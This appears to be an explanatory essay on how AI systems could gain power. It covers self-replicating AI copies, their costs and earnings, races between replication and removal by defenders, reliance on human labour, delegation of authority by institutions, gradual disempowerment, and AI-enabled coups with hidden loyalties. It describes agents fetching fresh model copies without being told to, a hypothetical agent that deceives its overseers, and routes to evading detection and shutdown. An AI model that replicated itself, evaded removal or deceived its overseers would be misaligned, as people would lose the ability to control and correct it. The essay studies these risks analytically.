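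The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no active defences, and the agents knew which server to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who took no part in the study, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips, but they did not test this.

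Household devices are easier to find and often poorly secured. In October 2026 Anthropic published self-replication experiments with smart appliances, Android TV boxes and similar devices. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, though Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. Anthropic projected that small models could replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

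Critics reply that the experiments were simplified, ran the controlling model outside the infected devices and do not show self-replication, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The second objection is the most serious, because if the model runs on a computer that somebody else can switch off, the system has a single point of failure however many devices it infects. In one experiment Anthropic did run a small model across 15 cheap TV boxes, but a model that needs all 15 at once would also need spares. If each box has a 99% chance of staying available on a given day, all 15 do so on only 86% of days.

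### What a copy costs and what it could earn

An ownerless system that doesn't steal its computing has to pay rent. Air and colleagues give 2026 cloud prices for the chips in their tests, which come to the following for a month of 730 hours:

| Model | Chips | Price per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | $5–8 | $3,650–5,840 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $1–2 | $730–1,460 |

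Qu and colleagues add the costs of outside tools, storage, transaction fees and failed attempts. The system breaks even when its expected income covers the total.

The best example of income they give is an AI agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, roughly ten cents a post. At that rate it would earn about $870 a month, which would pay for the smaller model at the lowest price and leave $140 for everything else, while the larger model would need four to seven times as much. But a person built and launched that agent, and one week's earnings are weak evidence that the income would last.

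Freelance work pays better if the system can finish it. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, one of the best agents completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. To break even,

payment per finished job × success rate ≥ cost of one attempt

Suppose an attempt at a job takes ten hours on two H100s that together cost $6.50 an hour, for a total of $65. To break even, a finished job would have to pay $2,600 at a 2.5% success rate, but only $130 at a 50% success rate. Agents have become much better at long tasks since 2025, so the true figure today is probably between the two. A server can also work on several jobs at once, which lowers the cost of each. But an AI freelancer that fails at half of its jobs will soon have trouble finding clients.

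A copy that breaks even can keep running, but it has to make a profit to pay for more copies. If it costs $1,000 a month to run and earns $1,100, it would take ten months to save enough for a second copy's first month. A million copies with an A100 each would cost about $9–18 billion a year, and at the same price per copy, Karnofsky's 320 million workers would cost trillions. So a population that earned its money from blog posts and odd jobs would stay small for a long time.

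### Weights, identity checks and competitors

A model's size makes it harder to copy unnoticed. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them would take about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit connection and more than two and a half hours over a 100-megabit one. O'Reilly thinks that sending this much data through a company's network after every break-in would almost certainly get the system caught. He may be too confident, since companies that work with AI move files of this size all the time. But most other companies don't, and they rarely own the chips needed to run the model.

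Keeping weights secret protects only against systems built on closed models, and open models are just months behind the frontier in hacking ability. A system built on an open model also has less need to transfer its weights from one machine to another. In some of Palisade's tests, agents instead downloaded a fresh copy of the model from Hugging Face without being told to.

Identity checks are a more promising barrier to renting computers and opening accounts. RepliBench includes the checks that financial services require. Models are relatively good at obtaining computing and money, but AISI tested only simplified versions of the checks. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could use cryptocurrency, which requires no bank account. The remaining barrier is the checks at cloud companies, which know their customers better and lose money if the police seize their machines. These checks work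 better against an escaped AI acting alone than against one with human accomplices, who could pass them on its behalf.

Competition is the strongest economic reason to doubt that AI systems could fund themselves. Anyone can rent the same open model and sell the same work under a company name, with a contract and a refund policy. The AI developer MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, so prices for routine AI work should fall towards that level. An ownerless system would have to match those prices while also paying to move and hide its copies and replace lost ones. It would save on salaries and taxes, but a small lawful firm that runs AI agents also has few salaries to pay.

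An AI system that funds itself may earn more from crime than from lawful work, partly because lawful firms don't compete with it there. Qu and colleagues warn that a system searching for income could end up committing fraud even if its creator didn't intend it to. It could also take over computers instead of renting them, which would cut its costs to almost nothing. The police and the owners of those computers would then have a strong reason to look for it.

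### Can anyone shut it down?

Qu and colleagues reduce the question of shutdown to a race. The population survives if copies appear faster than defenders remove them. If each copy produces new ones at rate s, and defenders remove each copy at rate r, the average population after time t is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((s − r)t)

A modest improvement in detection can determine whether a population of self-copying AI systems grows or shrinks. If each copy makes another every 30 days on average and lasts 40 days before somebody removes it, the population doubles about every 83 days. If defenders find and remove copies after 20 days instead, it halves about every 42 days.

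Even when s is greater than r, a population that starts with one copy can die out by chance. The probability of this is r/s, which is 75% in the first case. With ten starting copies it falls to about 6%, so the best time to act against the population is very early.

Air and colleagues are pessimistic about the race. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. The copies also set themselves up in different ways, which makes them harder to recognise. But the time needed to copy files is a poor estimate of s, because finding a suitable server could take far longer.

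The equation also assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time, but an organised effort could remove many at once. Copies of one model share behaviours and weaknesses, so a method that finds one will probably find many. Software companies can fix the flaw that the copies exploit, cloud companies can compare suspicious accounts, and courts can order exchanges to freeze funds. If all the copies share one wallet, losing it could bankrupt them all in a day. Separate wallets avoid this, but then a copy that runs out of money gets no help from the others.

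A complete shutdown would be harder. Anthropic warns that there is no central place to switch off such a population, and that the system, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to attack unfamiliar devices. OpenAI needed more than a week to find all the copies of a model on its own computers. A self-copying system would be running on computers that belong to thousands of owners in many countries, some of whom would never learn that their machines were involved.

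Qu and colleagues conclude that central control affects how common ownerless systems are, not whether they exist. That seems right, but how common they are matters more, because a million copies would be a very different problem from a handful on neglected servers.

AI companies have made replication less important in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a model's release. The earlier rules would have had little effect on open models anyway.

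### Survival, growth and takeover

A small population that spends most of its effort on surviving has little power, since it controls only a few computers and some money. It could still do harm, for example by running scams for years after its creator lost interest, and its victims would have nobody obvious to sue. Qu and colleagues suggest giving such systems a limited legal identity so that courts could fine them and seize their assets, while anyone who helped deploy them would remain liable.

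A small population of AI systems with no owner doesn't fit any of the three degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues describe, because it would be hard to remove but would cause limited damage. It would still be an active loss of control as long as nobody could direct or stop it.

As the population grew, it would gain more of every kind of power that money can buy. It could rent better chips or pay people to do what software can't, and AI agents can already hire humans for physical tasks through websites. Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a scenario that branches off from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, describes a more chaotic future than the original. Qu and colleagues point to botnets, networks of hijacked computers, which seemed marginal at first but went on to have lasting effects. Botnets are a good comparison for both the damage a growing population could do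 and its limits, because they have been a serious nuisance for decades but have not governed anyone.

To take over, a population of AI copies would have to overcome opponents with more computing power, better models and the law on their side. Copying alone would not be enough, and the population would probably need something like Karnofsky's AI headquarters, where nobody could interfere with its machines. A government could notice a population large enough to threaten it, and would have time to respond because growth through rented or stolen computers is likely to be slow.

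The main reason to worry about a small population is that it could become more capable without growing. Whenever a developer releases a better open model, the population could switch to it. In Palisade's demonstration, each copy passed the original instruction to the next, so part of the system's purpose was stored as text that a new model could follow. A stronger model might refuse. If it didn't, a population that had survived for years on scams and odd jobs could suddenly become much better at hacking, and it would already have computers, money and accounts.

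## The laboratory trial of AI help for novices

An AI system with its own computers and money would still need people for most physical work. It could use technology research, one of the superpowers on Bostrom's list, to design a weapon or a factory, but people would have to build it. The power it gets from scientific knowledge therefore depends partly on how well people can carry out its instructions.

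Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks in a real laboratory, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet but no AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests.

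Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks (the main measure) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
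| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Almost everyone failed on the main measure, and the groups differed by one person. The models seem to have helped more with parts of the work. People who had the models finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

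### What the interval means

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62.

If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28% could do it with AI. The interval runs from 15% to 52%, so AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helped at all is about 86%.

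The lack of a significant difference on the main measure is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper end of the interval does make a very large effect on a typical task, such as a fivefold increase, look unlikely for these models and these users.

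### Why novices gained so little

The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got the details wrong in a task that required exact genetic sequences and materials. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it and chose the right ones about as often as they did. A novice may not know enough to notice a model's mistake or to ask the right follow-up question.

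Some of the skill the novices lacked was also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to a model. During the trial, the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

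A trained technician could catch many of the errors that made the novices fail, so an AI system using the same model might have much more power if it worked through skilled people. The trial didn't test that, and it didn't test an AI agent that ran the project itself, since the participants had to decide what to ask and when.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But it was also harder because participants had only eight weeks and could not study the subject outside their sessions.

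### Newer models and weapons

The models in the trial are old. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. Palisade's replication tests found newer models much better at installing and running software, but this doesn't show that they are equally better at helping people in a laboratory. A better model could still correct the wrong sequences and materials, even if its user had no more manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

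Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic places the model at the company's threshold for known weapons but not at its threshold for novel ones.

These judgements don't contradict the trial. A company setting safeguards has to consider the most capable users and the risks it can't rule out, while the trial measured how novices did on average with older models. The distinction between known and novel weapons also matters for power. Help with a known weapon makes existing knowledge easier to use, which mostly increases the number of people who might succeed. A novel weapon could give its maker an ability that nobody else has, but it would probably require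 more experiments, so its maker would depend more on laboratories and skilled staff.

### Discoveries that need no laboratory

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics, where a system can do nearly all the work on a computer. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers had to withdraw a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, because the model had only found existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. By August 2026 the company had new results on long-standing problems, which it presented in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, on 372 problems.

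OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so by its own count the model fully solved about 6% of them. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000.

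About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the code states the original problem correctly. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this check for the new results.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of one wrong sign, which ruined an argument in the first and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). International Business Times'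 *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

The most famous problems have had more scrutiny:

- **Navier–Stokes.** OpenAI announced a solution in September to a case of this problem about the equations of fluid motion. A Cambridge team found that the Lean code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code does contain a valid solution.
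- **Yang–Mills.** Five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted its proof that a theory central to particle physics is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. OpenAI had not published that version.
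- **The Riemann hypothesis.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof made with Claude in November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays a report that researchers have verified it, but also calls it a "presumed" proof, so its status is less certain.

It is also hard to tell how much of a discovery belongs to the AI. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas for its Navier–Stokes solution, which OpenAI denies. In a similar dispute in biology, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but The New York Times reported that a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. That dispute is about credit, and the enzyme system could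 be real and important whoever found it.

If even half of the mathematical results hold up, AI can now solve many problems that had defeated experts. But this ability gives a system much less power than it might seem to. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, calls the proof very important but doubts it will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. Other results could be more useful. For example, OpenAI also claims to have disproved a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. If that disproof led to faster practical methods, an AI system could use them without help from people.

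AI's speed in mathematics is also a poor guide to how fast it could make discoveries in a laboratory. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In a laboratory, a single failed attempt can take that long, and the system may not learn whether the idea was wrong or somebody made a mistake.

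### Factories, power and repairs

An AI system depends on people to keep it running as well as to do experiments. It needs electricity, cooling and working chips, and people run the power stations, repair the cables and make the replacement parts. If 5% of the chips in a data centre failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years, but the electricity would probably fail long before that.

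This dependence is one of the main obstacles in a 2025 extinction-risk study by RAND, an American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, starting from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe them out.

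Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough, even if AI launched every one. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team did consider extinction through disease or extreme climate change plausible, but immensely difficult. They concluded that an AI system would need all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
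- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would still have to find the survivors after society collapsed

The last two requirements conflict for an early system, because it would be destroying the people whose help it needs. But extinction is very hard to cause, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to the study, AI could still cause considerable devastation if it had the aim, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. A system that only wanted to rule people could keep depending on their labour, as human rulers always have.

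Robots could eventually remove the dependence. Factories already use them for repetitive work in carefully arranged settings, but a repair crew has to deal with a different fault in a different place each time. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that leading models still struggled to reason about physical space, which a general-purpose repair robot would have to do well. Automating everything that keeps a laboratory running is also much harder than automating the laboratory itself, partly because robots wear out. A system that relied on them would need other robots to make spare parts, and mines and factories to supply the materials.

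### Could people supply the labour?

The usual reply is that an AI system doesn't need robots if it can hire or deceive people. A comment on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a forum post responding to the study, argues that a system in control of a population could order some people to attack others, or give a small group a false reason to build weapons. The system would also have no need to hurry, since people might never regain control.

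The reply is strong for ordinary work. An electrician can repair a generator without knowing who will benefit from the power, and most people work for organisations whose plans they never see. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* points out that people already mine materials for AI and spend trillions of dollars on it. An AI system trying to get more data centres might not have to deceive anyone, because companies are already eager to build them.

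An AI system would find it harder to get people to do difficult or suspicious work. The trial suggests that it can't simply hire anyone and send instructions. It would need people who already had the skills, and skilled people are better at recognising what a project is for. Specialists also depend on suppliers, employers and inspectors who may ask questions, and persuading a few people to help would not get around all of them.

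The comment also assumes that the system already controls the population, which is the hardest part. Workers could quit, refuse or report the system before a takeover, and would have much less freedom to refuse afterwards, although the system would still need them. An early AI system could gain a lot of power through human labour, but it could lose that power if enough people found out what they were working for and stopped together. That protection would weaken as robots took over the work of mining, running power stations and making repairs, and companies have commercial reasons to build those robots.

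## Authority that institutions give to AI systems

An AI system that an institution has put in charge of a decision doesn't need unusual ability. It also doesn't have to pay, persuade or deceive people, as it would if it recruited its own helpers, because staff, and often police and banks, already carry out what the institution decides.

### How advice becomes a decision

Many institutions start with a system that only gives advice and a member of staff who signs off. Whether that person makes the decision in practice depends on how much time they have. Suppose an office handles 20,000 cases a day and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Checking every case would take 625 people working eight hours each. With 25 reviewers, the office can check 800 cases, or 4%. The reviewers may overrule the system in any case, but in the other 96% its answer takes effect without a proper check.

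Competition makes it costly for an institution to keep more human reviewers than its rivals do. Suppose two insurers each handle a million claims a year. One pays $20 per claim for a person's review, and the other pays $1 for an AI review. The second insurer saves $19 million a year and can charge less, as long as its extra mistakes cost it less than that. Claimants bear most of the cost of a wrongly refused claim, so the second insurer may save money even if its system is much worse than a person at reviewing claims.

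A government that regularly had only minutes to respond to a crisis would be tempted to let software decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times its real speed, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote of the real crisis that a decision made within even 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

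Institutions are adopting AI quickly, but it is harder to tell how much they let it decide. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year before. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These surveys measure use, so a firm that drafts emails with AI counts the same as one that lets AI refuse loans.

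### Three systems with official authority

From 2016, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software that did simple arithmetic to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming unemployment benefit. The government demanded repayment unless the person could prove they didn't owe the money, sometimes with years-old payslips.

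Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the automated scheme sent out about that many notices a week. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that the method could not establish a debt, but the government kept using it until November 2019. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time in its three years, while the people who received the notices, who knew best that the sums were wrong, had the least power to overrule them.

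Robodebt is good evidence that a system with almost no ability can have great power over people, though it was not AI in the modern sense.

Armed forces often delegate decisions to automated systems to gain speed. The Patriot air-defence system classifies approaching aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to hold fire but little independent evidence for doing so. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more awareness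 and control.

Albania's Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents on a government website. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a "minister" that would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them from corruption. Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible to sit in parliament can be a minister, so the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella therefore had no legal authority of its own, and Rama could overrule it or switch it off.

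The government gave few details of who would check Diella's work, and by the end of 2025 there was little public evidence that it was deciding tenders. In December prosecutors had the director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. She may be innocent, but the case illustrates that even a system that can't be bribed would do little to prevent corruption if the people who write its instructions and choose its data are corrupt.

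How much a system decides depends on what happens when nobody intervenes, and its title is a poor guide to this. Robodebt's software had no title, yet its output cost hundreds of thousands of people money.

### Mistakes that the overseers miss

People can also lose control of a system while they are still checking it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering to this problem. The method treats an organisation as a control loop, in which a controller gives instructions, an actuator carries them out and a sensor reports the results. An accident can happen even if every part works as intended, because the parts may interact badly.

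Their worked example is an invented one. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag any that discuss a bombing. Human overseers check samples of the flagged and unflagged chats, compare the results with information from other sources and adjust the agent. Barrett and colleagues assume a highly capable agent, which in some versions deceives the overseers, so the example is not evidence that a weak system has ever escaped control in this way. But several of the failures they describe don't depend on the agent's ability:

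- The overseers rely on the agent so much that they go on using its results after they notice errors.
- They miscalculate its error rate from the samples and make the wrong correction, or none.
- They take so long to approve and install an update that the suspects have changed their code words.
- They add a keyword, which unexpectedly makes the agent less accurate overall.

Sampling is especially likely to miss rare mistakes. Suppose the agent leaves a million chats unflagged each day, and three of them discuss real plots. Overseers who read 1,000 at random have about a 0.3% chance of finding any of the three. If they did this every day for a year, with three new plots each day, they would still have a one-in-three chance of finding none. In that case, they would have read 365,000 chats without seeing a problem, which could look like excellent evidence that the agent was safe.

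A period without serious accidents can mislead an institution in the same way. If a system has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident each month, it has a 78% chance of getting through its first year without one. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations may take such luck as proof that their precautions were unnecessary, and relax them.

An agency in this position would have lost control, as Chin and colleagues define it, because it could no longer reliably achieve its goal of finding bombers.

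### Taking authority back

Delegation to an AI system is easiest to reverse while people still know how to do the work. If an office loses a fifth of its experienced assessors each year and hires no replacements, only about a third remain after five years. The office can still cancel the contract for its AI system, but it can no longer process its claims without one. A legal right to switch the system off does not provide what Chin and colleagues argue is needed to stay in control: ways to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.

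*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how dependence on AI could reinforce itself. Once AI speeds up business, companies need more AI to keep up, and managers who insist on deciding for themselves fall behind. Eventually essential infrastructure might depend on AI so heavily that removing the AI would risk collapse, much as a country can't shut off its power grid without immense harm.

Institutions can also get stuck with a system that isn't particularly good. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauges. Britain chose between competing gauges by law in 1846, and the United States converged on the same gauge largely because of the Civil War. Such choices last mainly because of sunk costs, established routines and the need to use what everyone else uses. A ministry that has built its databases and procedures around one company's AI could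 find it just as hard to switch.

Institutions don't always stay dependent on software. Australia abandoned Robodebt's averaging method once the government faced defeat in court. The courts could judge the method more easily because they did not use the software themselves. If judges, auditors and journalists all rely on the same few AI systems as the offices they scrutinise, those offices will face fewer independent checks.

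### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Humanity as a whole could lose control through many separate decisions to delegate, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems useful partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
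3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those results more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another. For example, companies can use their wealth to change laws in ways that make them richer.
6. If enough of these systems drift in the same direction, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events. In the end they might be unable even to keep themselves alive.

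None of these steps requires an AI system to seek power or disobey anyone.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of national income and consumer spending for about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for one another. States also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes.

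Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss, because crime might fall and incomes might rise while it happened.

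Important work could also drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, this drift could happen while people are still nominally doing the work. The paper adds that deferring to an AI system is not in itself a problem.

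Under the stricter test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. They could still hold formal authority. The British monarch, for example, still signs every act of parliament but has not refused one since 1708. The same history is also a reason to doubt that a transfer of power would be smooth and peaceful, because one English king was executed and another deposed before parliament was firmly in charge.

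### What the critics say

Jedlička mainly objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. People appear in them as onlookers, although people have often organised to resist disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in its 2023 strike. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He also doubts that the European Union, China and the United States would all reach the same outcome, since they regulate AI and protect workers so differently.

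These are good reasons to expect a more difficult transition, but weaker reasons to expect a better outcome, since the machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation. Kulveit and colleagues also think that governments with AI surveillance could shut down protests before they had any effect. Timing probably matters most, because workers who wait to strike until AI can replace them will have much less bargaining power.

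Voters have a similar opportunity. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, points out that people would keep the power to elect governments and regulate AI. They could ban it from critical sectors, let AI-run businesses grow only if they had proved trustworthy, or require developers to train models in different ways so that the models don't all share the same goals. A state that no longer needed its citizens might ignore their votes, but today's states still need their citizens. Anyone who predicts gradual disempowerment therefore has to explain why voters would fail to act in time.

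*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans can be selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might do better in all three respects and give people more effective control of their situation. Patients, for example, gain control over their lives when they let a surgeon make decisions during an operation. The essay considers extreme concentration of power and catastrophes from misaligned AI much more likely than gradual disempowerment.

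The surgeon comparison is reassuring because patients can choose another surgeon and other doctors can judge the results. It is less reassuring when nobody can replace or check the AI system. Whom the system is aligned with also matters. An AI system that faithfully serves a tax office might collect tax very efficiently and make tax decisions nearly impossible to appeal.

Kulveit and colleagues identify real pressures, and Robodebt is a small example of some of them. But they don't estimate how fast these pressures would take effect or how strong the resistance would be. Nobody else has measured these either, so their argument is more useful as a list of things to watch than as a forecast.

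### What stronger systems would inherit

Authority usually goes with the job. When a company replaces the model behind its purchasing agent with a better one, the new model gets the old one's accounts and permissions. A routine upgrade could therefore give a far more capable system the same power over other people's money without anyone deciding that the new system should have it.

The amount of access waiting for the first very powerful systems depends on what AI has already changed by then. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches three possible orders of events. The organisation, which researches the transition to advanced AI, does not compare them by access, but its descriptions suggest what each would leave behind:

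| Trajectory | What happens first | Access that stronger systems would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve very rapidly | Deep access inside one or a few AI companies, and little authority elsewhere |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents take on bigger and bigger tasks and drive growth in many industries | Company accounts, supply chains, laboratories and staff who are used to taking AI's instructions |
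| Epistemics first | People build AI into how they find information, make decisions and coordinate | The trust of decision-makers and influence over what they know, with less direct control of machines |

Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous, even though a hostile system would have to gain nearly all its outside access by hacking, persuasion or trade. Nobody outside the AI companies would have practice in dealing with such systems, and governments would have about the same tools as they do today.

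In the turbocharged economy, by contrast, AI would already have broad access to money, machines and workers, but people would have spent years learning to manage human-level agents. Laws on liability and permissions might be much better, but they might also be out of date, since Forethought thinks governments may struggle to keep up with industry and quite different groups may hold power by then.

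If AI transforms how people learn and reason before it transforms other fields, the result depends mostly on whether the AI is honest. Honest systems could help people understand the danger far better and agree on what to do. Misleading ones would be ideally placed to stop people from noticing a problem. A stronger system that took over a network of trusted AI systems would inherit the trust its predecessors had earned.

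Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention, partly because technology rarely advances in large jumps. Events in 2026 don't fit neatly into any one of the three paths. AI has sped up research at Anthropic, as it would on the silent path, but a growing share of firms also use it, and more than a billion people a week consult ChatGPT. The paths could easily overlap, and stronger systems would then have all three kinds of access at once.

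### When a few people control the systems

The same access could make a small group of people extremely powerful. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coup leaders have always needed many others to cooperate, above all soldiers and officials, who can refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems did these jobs, coup leaders would need far fewer people.

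Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems replace 950 of them, the chance rises to about 60%. The AI systems would have to cooperate and keep the plot secret, but not be better than people at any part of the job.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally, whereas human officers would have owed loyalty to the constitution. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that would stay hidden as other institutions adopted the model. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had only weaker systems.

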